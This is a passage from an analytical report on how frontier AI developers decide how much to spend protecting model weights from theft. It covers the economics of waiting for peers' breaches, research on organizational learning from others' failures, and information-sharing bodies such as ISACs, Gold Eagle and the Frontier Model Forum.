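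A peer's experience is also worth less than the table suggests, unless it is very clear. Suppose the 10 percent chance of theft continues every year. If the threat is real, the developer then has a 41 percent chance of losing the weights within five years, for an expected loss of $41 million. Paying $2 million to avoid that is worthwhile unless the developer thinks the chance that the threat is real is below one in twenty. A few quiet years at other companies can't justify that much confidence, because few thefts by capable states become public. News from peers will therefore rarely change whether a developer should buy a cheap control against a very large loss. It is more useful for deciding *which* controls to buy, since a developer can't afford all of them.

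Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, list the conditions under which underinvesting can be rational in the weakest-link model. The defender must be able to invest in response to attacks and must be unsure which attacks its opponents are best at. Successful attacks must not be catastrophic, and the sunk cost of upgrading the defenses must be fairly small. A developer is unsure about its attackers, but it does not meet the other conditions in the case of a decisive theft. After such a theft, it can only protect its next model, and some upgrades are expensive and slow. Böhme and Moore found that, at moderate levels of uncertainty, adding sunk costs to their model leads the defender to protect more at the start.

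### Paying to find the weak point

A developer can also buy information about its weaknesses by paying for a penetration test, in which someone plays the attacker. Heitzenrater and colleagues note that later work on the weakest-link model treats such testing as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty. If the test works, it reveals the same weak point that an intruder would have found, without the loss.

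Suppose a developer knows that one of five routes to its weights is open but not which one, and closing each route costs $2 million. Closing all five would cost $10 million. A $500,000 test that always finds the open route would reduce the total to $2.5 million. If the test finds it only 80 percent of the time, and the developer closes all five routes whenever the test fails, the expected total is $4.1 million. Even an unreliable test is worth far more than its price here, but only because the developer doesn't treat a failed test as proof of safety. (These figures are illustrative too, and a real developer wouldn't know how many routes were open.)

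One test is unlikely to be enough. Once the developer closes the cheapest route to the weights, the testers can start on the next cheapest. It makes sense to continue until the remaining attacks would cost an opponent more than the weights are worth to it. A developer might reach that point fairly soon against criminals, but never against an intelligence service that treats frontier weights as a top priority, in which case it would have to decide when to stop on other grounds.

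### If everyone waits for someone else

Each developer pays for its own tests and controls, but everyone can learn from a theft at one of them. Economists say a company is free-riding when it benefits from something regardless of how much it contributes. Gordon and colleagues name free-riding as a major reason firms are reluctant to share security information, and in their example of a useful sharing group, they assume that the group keeps free-riders out. But if a theft becomes public, other developers can free-ride on it without joining any group.

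A developer may also have more reason to wait than the $100 million figure implies, because it can go on selling access to its weights after they have been copied. In the breaches that Gordon and colleagues studied, company earnings often suffered in the year of the breach, but the long-term effect on measures such as the share price was usually not significant. Suppose, then, that six developers face the same choice as before, but that a theft would cost the victim itself only $10 million.

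Each developer now expects to pay $1.4 million if it waits a year, compared with $2 million if it buys the control immediately (again assuming that the year settles the question). All six wait, and together they save an expected $3.6 million. If the threat is real, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of them loses its weights that year. The first victim loses $10 million and the others learn from its breach for free, but no developer can make sure that it won't be the first victim.

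Most of the harm from a theft may fall on people outside the industry. Someone could use the stolen model for cyberattacks or to help build a weapon, and the developer wouldn't have to pay for most of the damage. If each theft did $1 billion of harm to outsiders, the six developers' decision to wait would save them $3.6 million but cause the public an expected $300 million of harm. The developers would still choose to wait if they counted only their own losses. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model leaves out such public costs and that governments might need to correct for them. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave these costs little, if any, weight in their investment decisions.

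Telling developers about the danger won't fix this by itself, because each of the six already knows the odds. In a survey by Gordon and colleagues, executives said that cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives would do the most to make their firms spend more on security, and that government incentives based on information sharing would do little. Executives have an obvious interest in asking for money, but their answers fit the example. More accurate information helps a developer minimize its own costs, but the developer still leaves out the costs to everyone else.

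Free-riding is less attractive when attackers can choose their targets. Böhme and Moore describe how criminals who control networks of hijacked computers gather at the most careless internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. A developer that waits for someone else's breach while its competitors improve their security may likewise become the easiest place to steal a frontier model, and so be more likely to lose its weights first. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) also finds that when the attacker can respond to the defender, the best level of investment is generally well above what the older Gordon-Loeb model recommends, because that model treats the attacker as a fixed hazard.

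But this gives a developer a selfish reason only to keep up with the others. If all six have equally weak security, none is an easier target than the rest, and none gains much by getting far ahead.

### What it still makes sense to put off

A developer still need not buy every control its security team proposes. Gordon and colleagues point out that a chief security officer takes the blame for a breach and so has a personal reason to want the money now. A finance chief who asks for better evidence may be doing a useful job.

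Waiting becomes more attractive as controls get more expensive. In the example with a $100 million theft, it is cheaper to wait a year if the control costs more than about $9 million. For a control that costs $15 million, waiting has an expected cost of about $11.8 million, because the developer has an even chance of never needing to pay for it. This assumes that the developer gets a clear answer within the year. If nothing happens and the developer buys the control anyway, waiting adds about $4 million to its expected costs. So a developer that postpones an expensive control should be able to name what it expects to learn, from whom and by when. Postponing the decision until after a test in March may be a good plan, but just waiting to see whether anyone is robbed is a poor one.

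The threat can also be too vague for anyone to know what to buy. If researchers have shown that an attack on some hardware is possible in principle, but no one has a tested defense, buying the first product on the market could waste money and staff time. The developer might pay for a small trial instead. Much of what a developer protects is also ordinary, such as office laptops, expense accounts and marketing plans. Attacks on these are frequent and the losses are limited, so the developer can learn from attacks as they come. Barth and colleagues recommend that a security team doing this consider all the past attacks against it, giving older ones less weight, rather than overreact to the latest.

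For controls that protect the weights, installation time matters as well as price. In the example, the developer can buy the control and switch it on the same day. If installation takes two years, a developer that learns today from a peer's breach that the threat is real still has a 19 percent chance of losing its weights before the control works, which is an expected loss of $19 million. To protect against that loss, it would have had to place a $2 million order two years earlier, when it still thought the odds were even.

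## Do organizations learn from other organizations' failures?

The calculations so far assume that a developer that hears about a peer's breach will act on the news. Companies sometimes do. *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Security* (Zhang, 2022) gives the example of Hyatt, which overhauled its security program after hackers broke into Marriott, a rival hotel chain with similar risks. Home Depot, which suffered a breach in 2014, the year after Target did, is a less encouraging example. *Learning from Digital Failures?* (Say and Vasudeva, 2020) recounts that Home Depot's managers had reacted slowly to threats since 2008. Former employees said the answer was "We sell hammers" when staff asked for new software and training.

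Anecdotes like these can't show which reaction is typical. To find out, researchers have studied decades of records from banks, rocket launches, railroads and airlines, and more recently from hacked companies. The older industries seem to learn better than the hacked companies, though part of the difference may be a statistical artifact.

### Banks, rockets, railroads and airlines

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive after failures and near-failures at other banks and at thrifts, which are savings institutions that do some of the same business. These events improved a bank's chances more when they happened in its local market, whether at a bank or a thrift. Other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures, while thrifts' near-failures and failures had about the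 same effect.

Kim and Miner found that near-failures of neighboring banks helped a bank survive more than outright failures did, so at least some of the effect is probably learning. If banks benefited only by picking up a collapsed neighbor's customers, outright failures should help more, since a bank that recovers keeps its customers. Near-failures might teach more because the troubled bank is still there, and others can see what it did to recover.

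Nobody can compare this with what banks learn from their own outright failures, because a failed bank no longer exists. That makes banking a better match for the theft of model weights than the other three industries, where an organization can fail, repair the damage and try again.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examines organizations that launch rockets into orbit. These organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how well they learned from it. This is a good reason to study failures, but comparing failure with success leaves open how much an organization can learn from another organization's failures.

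The most direct comparison between learning from one's own failures and learning from others' is *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007), which analyzed accident costs at the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from its own target, the railroad benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from other railroads'. Dahlin and Baum attribute this to managers refining what they already do when results are close to the target, and searching more widely only when results depart from it.

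Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning From Complexity*, studied accidents and less serious incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Accident rates fell more when an airline's earlier errors had a mix of causes than when they had similar ones. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make people search more deeply instead of settling for a simple explanation such as pilot error. In an earlier version of the research, under the same title, Haunschild and Ni (2000) reported that generalist airlines, those with a broad range of business, learned from other airlines' experience.

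### Learning that shows up in random numbers

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) describes a problem with the way researchers usually measure learning from failure. They take a long record of attempts and check whether the chance of failure at each attempt depends on the organization's number of previous successes and failures. If more past failures go with a lower chance of failing now, they conclude that the organization learned from its failures.

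Bennett and Snyder tested this method on random data. They generated series of 1,000 attempts with the same 1 percent chance of failure every time, so there was no learning to detect. The method still found statistically significant learning far more often than it should have.

In the attempts after an organization's third failure, up to and including its fourth, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes goes up with each attempt. Each such stretch ends in a failure by definition, so the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, even if a coin toss decided each attempt. In the model, past successes therefore appear to make failure more likely and, to offset this, past failures appear to make it less likely. A second problem is that running totals drift over time without settling, which makes the usual significance tests too lenient.

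Bennett and Snyder then looked at liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. With the usual method, transplant centers seemed to learn from deaths within a day of surgery, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble the real records. When Bennett and Snyder looked at the previous operation instead of the running totals, they found no sign of learning. If anything, a death raised the next patient's risk of dying within a day by about 0.7 percentage points, from a base of about 1 percent.

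They list the launch, railroad and airline studies among those that use similar models, but don't claim to refute them, because each study differs from the standard model in ways that may reduce the problem.

The problem mainly affects estimates of how much an organization learns from its own failures. Other organizations' failures aren't tied to its record in the same mechanical way, so a study that finds more learning from one's own failures may partly be measuring this error. But the total number of failures in an industry can only rise, and technology tends to improve over the same years, so a researcher who doesn't separate the two will credit other companies' accidents with improvements that would have happened anyway.

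People who study organizations from the inside are more pessimistic. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserved blame. Most said 2 to 5 percent, but they said 70 to 90 percent were treated as if they did. Edmondson concludes that many failures go unreported. Competitors are unlikely to hear of a failure that employees hide from their own colleagues.

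Organizations can probably learn from other organizations' failures, but there is little reason to trust any particular estimate of how much they learn.

### Disclosure, spending and security

After reading about a competitor's breach, a company might write more about its own cyber risks, spend more on security, or become harder to break into. Only the last of these protects data, but researchers can observe public statements and budgets much more easily.

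#### What companies say, and what investors think

Zhang studied the annual reports of more than 3,000 US public companies from 2011 to 2017, and counted companies that sold similar products as peers. When a company's peers suffered breaches, it wrote more about cyber risk, but less specifically. Zhang measured specificity by comparing the wording of each company's warnings with that of all the others from the same year. The effect on wording was small. Each additional breach at a peer made a company's wording more generic by 0.010 to 0.014 standard deviations, so ten in one year would add up to less than 0.15.

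Zhang suggests that managers may worry about giving attackers useful details or alarming already nervous investors. The effect was larger when the public was paying more attention to data breaches, and smaller at companies that had invested more in security. But similar wording is an imperfect measure of vagueness, because companies' reports would also sound more alike if many of them bought the same control after a breach and described it accurately.

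Investors react to breaches at other companies. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) examined 353 breaches by outsiders between January 2010 and March 2018 and tracked the share prices of competitors that had not been breached. A breach could help these competitors if customers left the victim for them, which economists call a competition effect. It could also hurt them if investors thought they might be next or might already have an undetected intruder, which economists call contagion.

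Contagion was stronger on average. Over the three days around an announcement, competitors' shares did about 0.13 percent worse than expected, a combined loss of roughly $148 million per breach. With an average of 33 competitors, each lost about $4.5 million, against an average company value of $3.35 billion. Many boards might never notice a loss that small. Haislip and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on having so many competitors in the sample, and that it became less significant with a smaller sample.

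Auditors also charged these competitors more in the year of the breach. Gaining customers from a rival shouldn't make a company riskier to audit, so this supports the contagion explanation. But share prices and audit fees reflect what outsiders believed about these companies, so they don't show whether the companies changed anything.

Zhang also cites work by Ashraf that links peers' breaches to weaknesses in companies' internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its records and systems reliable. Zhang takes this as evidence that companies may learn from peers and try to become more resilient. Internal controls are more closely tied to security than the length of an annual report is, but a company can pass an audit of its controls and still be easy for a skilled intruder to enter.

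#### What companies spend

There is much more evidence about spending after a company's own breach than after someone else's. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used government surveys of 722 UK firms from 2018 to 2020. The surveys asked each firm about its most disruptive breach of the past year and what it had done to prevent another. Only 4.2 percent, about 30 firms, said they had increased security spending.

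Firms with costlier breaches were more likely to increase their budgets. The survey put costs on a 12-step scale, from under £100 to £5 million or more, and each step up was associated with about 27 percent higher odds of a budget increase. The typical breach cost around £1,000, near the bottom of the scale, which helps explain why so few firms increased their budgets. At the high end of costs, Target and the other large companies that Gordon and colleagues studied all spent more after breaches that made national news.

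Shaikh and Siponen also found that cost mattered more when an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, discovered the breach. In those cases, each step up the cost scale was associated with about 69 percent higher odds of an increase, compared with about 12 percent when the firm found the breach itself. It makes sense that a firm would lose confidence in its defenses when an outsider finds the intruder, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The reported p-value of 0.044 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09.

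So few firms increase security spending after their own breach that it would be surprising if many did so after reading about someone else's. They may be influenced more by how much other organizations spend. Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2019), in *The Changing Tides of Investments and Strategies*, followed US hospitals over several years and measured how far each one's security investment was from the industry norm. Hospitals moved toward the norm over time and also adjusted their spending after their own breaches.

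Moving toward the norm is one way to learn from peers, but it may be a bad one. Li and colleagues also found that hospitals that scored higher for departing from the norm had fewer breaches. If, as seems likely, a higher score mostly means spending more than other hospitals, a hospital that moves back toward the average gives up some of its protection.

#### Whether anyone becomes harder to breach

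Few researchers have checked whether companies suffer fewer breaches after learning about another organization's. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a related finding from healthcare in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*. Security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer failures than those made afterward, and were more cost-effective. The benefit of investing early was smaller when outside pressure had forced the investment. Organizations that invest early and by choice are probably better run in other ways, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every increase in security spending as equally valuable.

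Zhang found a clearer fall in breaches among hospitals that joined health information exchanges, networks through which hospitals share patient records. Joining lowered a hospital's chance of a breach by 1.7 percentage points, or about a third. Hacking became less common, while physical breaches and breaches by insiders did not change significantly. The benefit was larger for hospitals with stronger security capabilities of their own, and after laws on the security of exchanges took effect. The hospitals had joined to share records, not to learn from each other's failures, but connecting their systems gave each one a reason to care how well the others protected theirs.

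### Responses aimed at outsiders

Say and Vasudeva followed 8,760 US public companies from 2005 to 2016, of which 180 had a total of 275 breaches in which hackers or insiders exposed personal information. They studied whether companies responded to a breach in either of two drastic ways, and whether doing so prevented another breach. One was selling a business that had little to do with the company's main one, which left it with fewer kinds of computer system to protect. The other was replacing the chief technology officer or whoever did that job.

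A breach made a company about five times as likely to sell an unrelated business and about ten times as likely to replace its technology chief. Say and Vasudeva also accounted for breaches at other companies in the same industry, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of a company's own breaches and its peers' breaches. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how likely something is at any given time. A ratio of 2 means twice as likely, and 1 means no difference.

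| Breaches in the past three years | Selling an unrelated business | Replacing the technology chief | Having another breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had one itself | 3.1 | 10.8 | 0.38 |
| Each additional breach at a peer | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Companies reorganized more when their peers had more breaches. A company whose peers had ten more breaches would be nearly three times as likely to sell an unrelated business and about six times as likely to replace its technology chief, although both changes could also have become more common over those years for other reasons. But there is no sign that peers' breaches made a company safer. If anything, companies whose peers had more breaches were slightly more likely to be breached again, perhaps because hackers favor their industries.

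The 0.38 for a company's own breaches looks much better, but part of the apparent improvement may come from the method. The model compares each company with itself at other times, and a company that had two breaches in total has only one left after the first. This makes the first breach look protective even if the company learned nothing.

Selling an unrelated business lowered the risk of another breach by an estimated 58 percent, while replacing the technology chief made no significant difference. Say and Vasudeva conclude that selling a business makes a real change and that replacing an executive is often for show. Breached companies were more likely to replace the technology chief when earnings were good, which suggests that a company with no financial reason for a bigger upheaval may settle for a symbolic change. One executive they interviewed described a new technology chief who made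 changes across the company and left after nine months, followed by two more who didn't stay long either. The executive wasn't sure that anything had really changed.

The numbers behind this conclusion are less decisive than the story. The estimates for later breaches come from 217 companies at most. Going by the reported standard errors, the 95 percent range for selling a business runs from an 83 percent reduction in risk to a 7 percent increase. For replacing the technology chief, it runs from about a quarter of the original risk to seven times as much. So new technology chiefs might be useless, or they might help as much as selling a business does. Selling a business also removes computers and records that someone could otherwise have stolen from, so it could reduce breaches even if nobody learned anything. (For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent might be keeping copies of the weights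 in fewer places, which would be worth doing whatever the reason.)

Job advertisements give better evidence that companies respond to several audiences at once. Bana and colleagues compared breached companies with others and found that a breach made a company about two percentage points more likely to advertise for cybersecurity staff, and also about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. They call the security hiring substantive and the rest symbolic, comparing the first to installing an alarm and the second to putting up a sticker that says there is one. "Symbolic" is a little unfair to the lawyers, since a breached company has legal duties, but hiring them doesn't prevent another breach.

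Companies shifted toward hiring security staff when a breach got a lot of attention from the press and the public, but most breaches get little attention. More recently, *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, described a study of 1,014 breaches at US companies from 2021 to 2024. After repeated breaches, companies generally invested more in cybersecurity. They also usually raised spending on research, advertising or both, though advertising may win back customers without making systems more secure.

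### A handful of rival AI developers

Organizations seem to learn the most from others' failures when those failures happen close by, do serious damage and have causes that people understand. Managers also need a reason to look beyond their own organization's record. Frontier developers meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

AI developers have many organizations similar enough to learn from, including some outside AI. Banks learned from trouble at thrifts as well as at other banks, as long as it was local. For a developer, "local" might mean sharing a cloud provider, a contractor or a piece of software. A breach at another customer of its cloud provider could be more useful to study than one at a rival that runs its own data centers, even if that customer does no AI work. Looking beyond AI would also give a developer more cases with a wider mix of causes, which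 seemed to help the airlines. Six developers probably won't have enough known breaches between them to provide that.

Severity is a bigger problem. Few UK firms increased spending after a breach that cost them little, and most of the events a developer could learn from before a theft will cost little. Suppose an intruder reads an engineer's email at a rival company for a week and then loses access. The rival might spend a few days cleaning up. Managers elsewhere will take this seriously only if they ask what the intruder could have reached from that account, because the cleanup cost is almost no guide to that.

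Developers also have a harder time than railroads or airlines finding out what caused a rival's failure. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* describes four ways a railroad can learn from accidents. It can analyze its own, copy how other railroads responded to theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new rules that regulators base on patterns across the whole system. A developer that reads about a rival's breach in the news can mostly only copy the rival's response. The most visible parts of that response may be meant for investors and customers, so the developer could easily copy the appointment of a new security chief and miss a change to the rival's servers.

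Publicity pushed breached companies to hire security staff, but it also made their peers' public warnings more generic. A well-publicized breach at one AI developer might likewise lead that developer to improve its security while making others less willing to describe their own weaknesses.

Having so few developers could make it easier to raise the industry's standards. If one of six equal developers doubled its security spending, the average would rise by about 17 percent. If one of 100 equal hospitals did the same, the average would rise by only 1 percent. So if developers move toward the average as hospitals do, one ambitious company could get the others to spend substantially more, as long as they can see what it is doing. But the same tendency could lead the ambitious company to cut its own spending back toward the average.

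The railroad result is probably the most worrying for AI developers. Railroads made more use of others' accidents when their own accident rate moved away from its target. A developer whose target is to have no known thefts has met that target every year so far, and would still meet it if someone stole its weights unnoticed. If developers behave like railroads, those with clean records will keep refining what they already do and take little interest in anyone else's breaches. A developer could avoid this by choosing a target it can miss before it loses anything. For example, it could track how many hours hired attackers spend in its systems before anyone notices, or how many of the weaknesses behind other companies' breaches it checks for in its own systems within a month of hearing about them.

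## What do information-sharing bodies give their members?

A developer can check its own systems for the weakness behind a competitor's breach only if it learns what the weakness was, and news stories rarely include that detail. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) exist so that companies can tell each other about attacks directly. They are good at passing on the signs of a particular attack, such as the address of the server it came from, but do less to explain why the attack worked, which a developer would most need to know to protect its weights.

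### How an ISAC works

The idea for information-sharing bodies came from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect the power, banking, telecommunications and other systems that the United States depends on. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the directive encouraged them to set up a center that would gather reports of attacks, remove identifying details and share the results with industry and government. Companies instead created separate centers for different industries, starting with finance in 1999.

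Most ISACs are nonprofits that charge their members a fee. Staff check that an applicant belongs to the industry, and the new member agrees to rules about what it may do with other members' information. These rules usually follow the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender gives each item a color. Red is only for the people in the conversation. Amber lets recipients tell colleagues and customers who need to know, and a stricter version of amber keeps the information inside the recipient's organization. Green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear means anyone may read the item. Many ISACs also let members submit reports anonymously.

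Suppose an engineer at a member company opens an email attachment that installs a malicious program. The security team finds the program and sees it contacting a server. The team sends the ISAC the server's address, a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents) and the wording of the email. It marks the report amber and asks to stay anonymous.

The ISAC's analysts check that the server doesn't also host innocent websites, because members who blocked its address would block those too. By the afternoon they have sent every member an alert. They also send a machine-readable copy in a standard format (STIX) over a standard protocol (TAXII), so members' firewalls can start blocking the address before anyone has read the alert. Members also search their old logs. One finds that a laptop contacted the server nine days ago, and discovers an intruder it had missed.

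Two weeks later, the analysts publish a longer report. It explains that the intruder at the first company moved from the engineer's laptop to more important systems by phoning the IT help desk, which reset an administrator's password without checking who was calling. The attackers have probably changed servers by then, so the address is useless, but members whose help desks would also reset a password without checking the caller's identity can still fix that.

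In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders can recognize them. The table applies the same idea to this example and adds the lesson about the help desk. The lifetimes are rough estimates.

| What members share | Example | How long it helps | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address or file fingerprint | The server abroad | Hours to weeks | Rents another server, or changes one byte of the file |
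| Tool | A program that copies files out slowly | Months | Writes or buys another |
| Method | Phoning the help desk for a new password | Often years | Learns another way in |
| Cause and control | The help desk didn't verify callers | Until members fix it | Has to find a different weakness |

Computers can share the addresses used in an attack within seconds, and these addresses reveal little about the victim. But explaining what caused the breach takes an investigation, and the victim also has to admit its mistakes.

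### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly studied indicators, because they can count them. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared dozens of public and commercial feeds of suspicious internet addresses and malicious files. Most of the addresses in a typical feed appeared in no other. This suggested that all the feeds were missing a lot, though it could also mean that each was good at finding different threats. To check, the researchers looked at which computers were probing a large block of unused internet addresses, which nobody has an honest reason to contact. The feeds had listed only a small fraction of those computers.

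Expensive feeds about advanced attackers have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading paid services. For 22 attacker groups that both tracked, the services' indicators overlapped by 2.5 to 4 percent on average. Indicators that appeared in both reached the second service about a month later on average, by which time a spy who needed a week to copy a set of model weights would have finished.

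A larger community doesn't necessarily find more. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, in which more than 4,000 volunteers shared information about attacks that exploited the pandemic. It was the largest volunteer community of its kind that the researchers knew of, but it mostly collected information that the security industry already had.

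The coalition's quality control was part of the reason. Before adding a website to its blocklist, the coalition automatically checked whether existing security products also flagged it as malicious. This kept false alarms low but rejected many of the volunteers' findings. Only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the sites on the blocklist were related to COVID-19.

The small part of the list that concerned COVID was much more valuable. *Helping hands* found that existing detection systems had already flagged only 25.1 percent of the COVID-related sites when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4 percent of sites on the whole list. This is encouraging for AI developers, who could look for attacks that a general security company wouldn't recognize. But it also suggests that they shouldn't require corroboration before passing on a warning, because nobody else can confirm an attack that only one developer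 has seen.

The US government has run its own free system for exchanging indicators, called Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. One reason was that a major contributor, a federal agency, stopped sharing because of security concerns about the transfer. The inspector general also criticized the lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

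It's hard to know how much protection anyone lost from the 93 percent fall in indicators, since many of the missing ones may have been stale or available elsewhere. None of these studies measured whether members of a sharing body suffered fewer breaches. They do show how much a voluntary system can depend on a single contributor, and in a group of six AI developers, every member would be that important.

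### Why members hold back

Using an economic model, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found in 2003 that firms each spend less on security when they share security information. A firm that learns from others can get the same protection for less money, and may even end up better protected. But each firm has an incentive to accept other firms' information while withholding its own.

In a made-up example, six developers each suffer one intrusion a year. Reporting an intrusion costs the victim $100,000 in legal work and possible embarrassment, and the report is worth $50,000 to each of the other five. If all six report, each receives information worth $250,000, for a net gain of $150,000. But a developer that stays silent while the others report gains the full $250,000. Each developer saves $100,000 by staying silent, whatever the others do, and if all six reason this way, none of them reports and none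 learns from the others.

An ISAC could expel members that never contribute, but it can't easily tell whether a member with nothing to report has excellent security, is hiding its intrusions, or hasn't noticed them.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more optimistic result. In their model, where customers care about security and firms compete for them on price, sharing information makes spending on security more worthwhile, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries, where customers can easily switch between products.

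I expect the 2003 model, in which firms free-ride, to be a better guide to weight security than Gal-Or and Ghose's model, even if theirs is right about customer data. Their model seems to favor sharing among AI developers, which are large and compete fiercely, but it relies on customers rewarding firms for being secure. Customers care a lot about whether a developer leaks their private documents, and much less about whether someone steals the weights, since the service would carry on as before.

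Competition law also makes companies cautious, because regulators may suspect that rivals who exchange confidential information are coordinating prices or product plans too. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem, but lawyers at a company with a lot to lose may still prefer not to share. They also worry that a customer, shareholder or regulator could use a frank account of a breach against the company.

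#### The 2015 Act

Congress tried to remove these worries with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, the Act protects companies that meet its conditions from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat information with the federal government. The public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. The Act also covers exchanges between companies.

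These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The Act defines indicators broadly enough to include vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, so a description of how the caller fooled the help desk would probably qualify. It is less clear whether an account of why managers had ignored three warnings about the help desk would qualify, even though other companies might learn the most from it.

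The Act has also become unreliable. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions with further gaps between them. A stopgap funding bill moved the latest expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In a letter, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill includes one, but the Senate version does not.

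The dispute is mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (also abbreviated CISA), not threat information. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, accuses it of having threatened free speech, which the Biden administration denied. He wants any long-term renewal to come with limits on the agency, while the Trump administration's cyber officials want a simple renewal. Sharing would still be legal after a lapse, but a company deciding whether to join a new body can't count on the protections lasting through its first year.

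#### Meeting with the government

Companies also need somewhere to talk to officials in private. For almost two decades, they could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose meetings were exempt from the openness rules for federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025 and has planned a successor called ANCHOR-CI.

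CISA was still developing the replacement in February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the old council never had an explicit focus on cybersecurity. The new framework would let CISA set up working groups on particular topics and include operators that had no clear place before. AI developers might be among them, because the US government doesn't treat AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to change that and make CISA the lead agency.

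### What exists for AI companies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported in February 2026 that CISA's Andersen described it as a "pre-decisional memo" still moving through government. He knew of no launch date, and the center doesn't seem to have publicly launched since. CISA's role in AI policy is also not very secure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the agency had been absent from public discussions of the new task force.

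IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, doubts that a new body is necessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that there are no separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI-related threats, and the government can already send it sensitive intelligence. It has an interest in not gaining a competitor, but its point about duplication seems fair. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, was less sure. In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, he said that "phishing is still phishing" when AI does it, but that AI threats might turn out to be fundamentally different.

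This argument is mostly about attacks that use AI. A hospital wants to know about AI-written phishing emails, and perhaps about flaws in the AI products it has bought. A frontier developer also wants to know who is trying to steal its weights, and how. The Action Plan's stated purpose is to share AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which suggests a body that would mainly serve hospitals, banks and other users of AI. Developers would probably share much of what they know about misuse of their models but learn little about protecting their weights.

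Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a version of an AI-ISAC that would suit developers better, in which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Their main concern is attackers who secretly alter a model. Much of the same intelligence would also help against theft, because an intruder who can tamper with weights can often read them too.

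#### Gold Eagle

The government has moved faster on software flaws. On July 14, 2026, it launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that the Treasury manages. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds, without duplicating each other's work. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritizing reports.

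Gold Eagle sends selected reports to an older platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers and software makers can coordinate a fix before they announce the flaw. Developers benefit because they run much of the same software as everyone else. But no one would have learned from a list of software flaws about the help desk, or about misused credentials like those in the Fireworks AI breach. K&L Gates warns that companies shouldn't assume the 2015 Act protects what they submit, because it's unclear whether a report sent through a university platform counts as sharing with the government.

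#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, is the closest thing frontier developers have to an ISAC. Its members in mid-2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, was not a member, and neither was any Chinese developer.

All the members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

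- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers are and how they operate
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons

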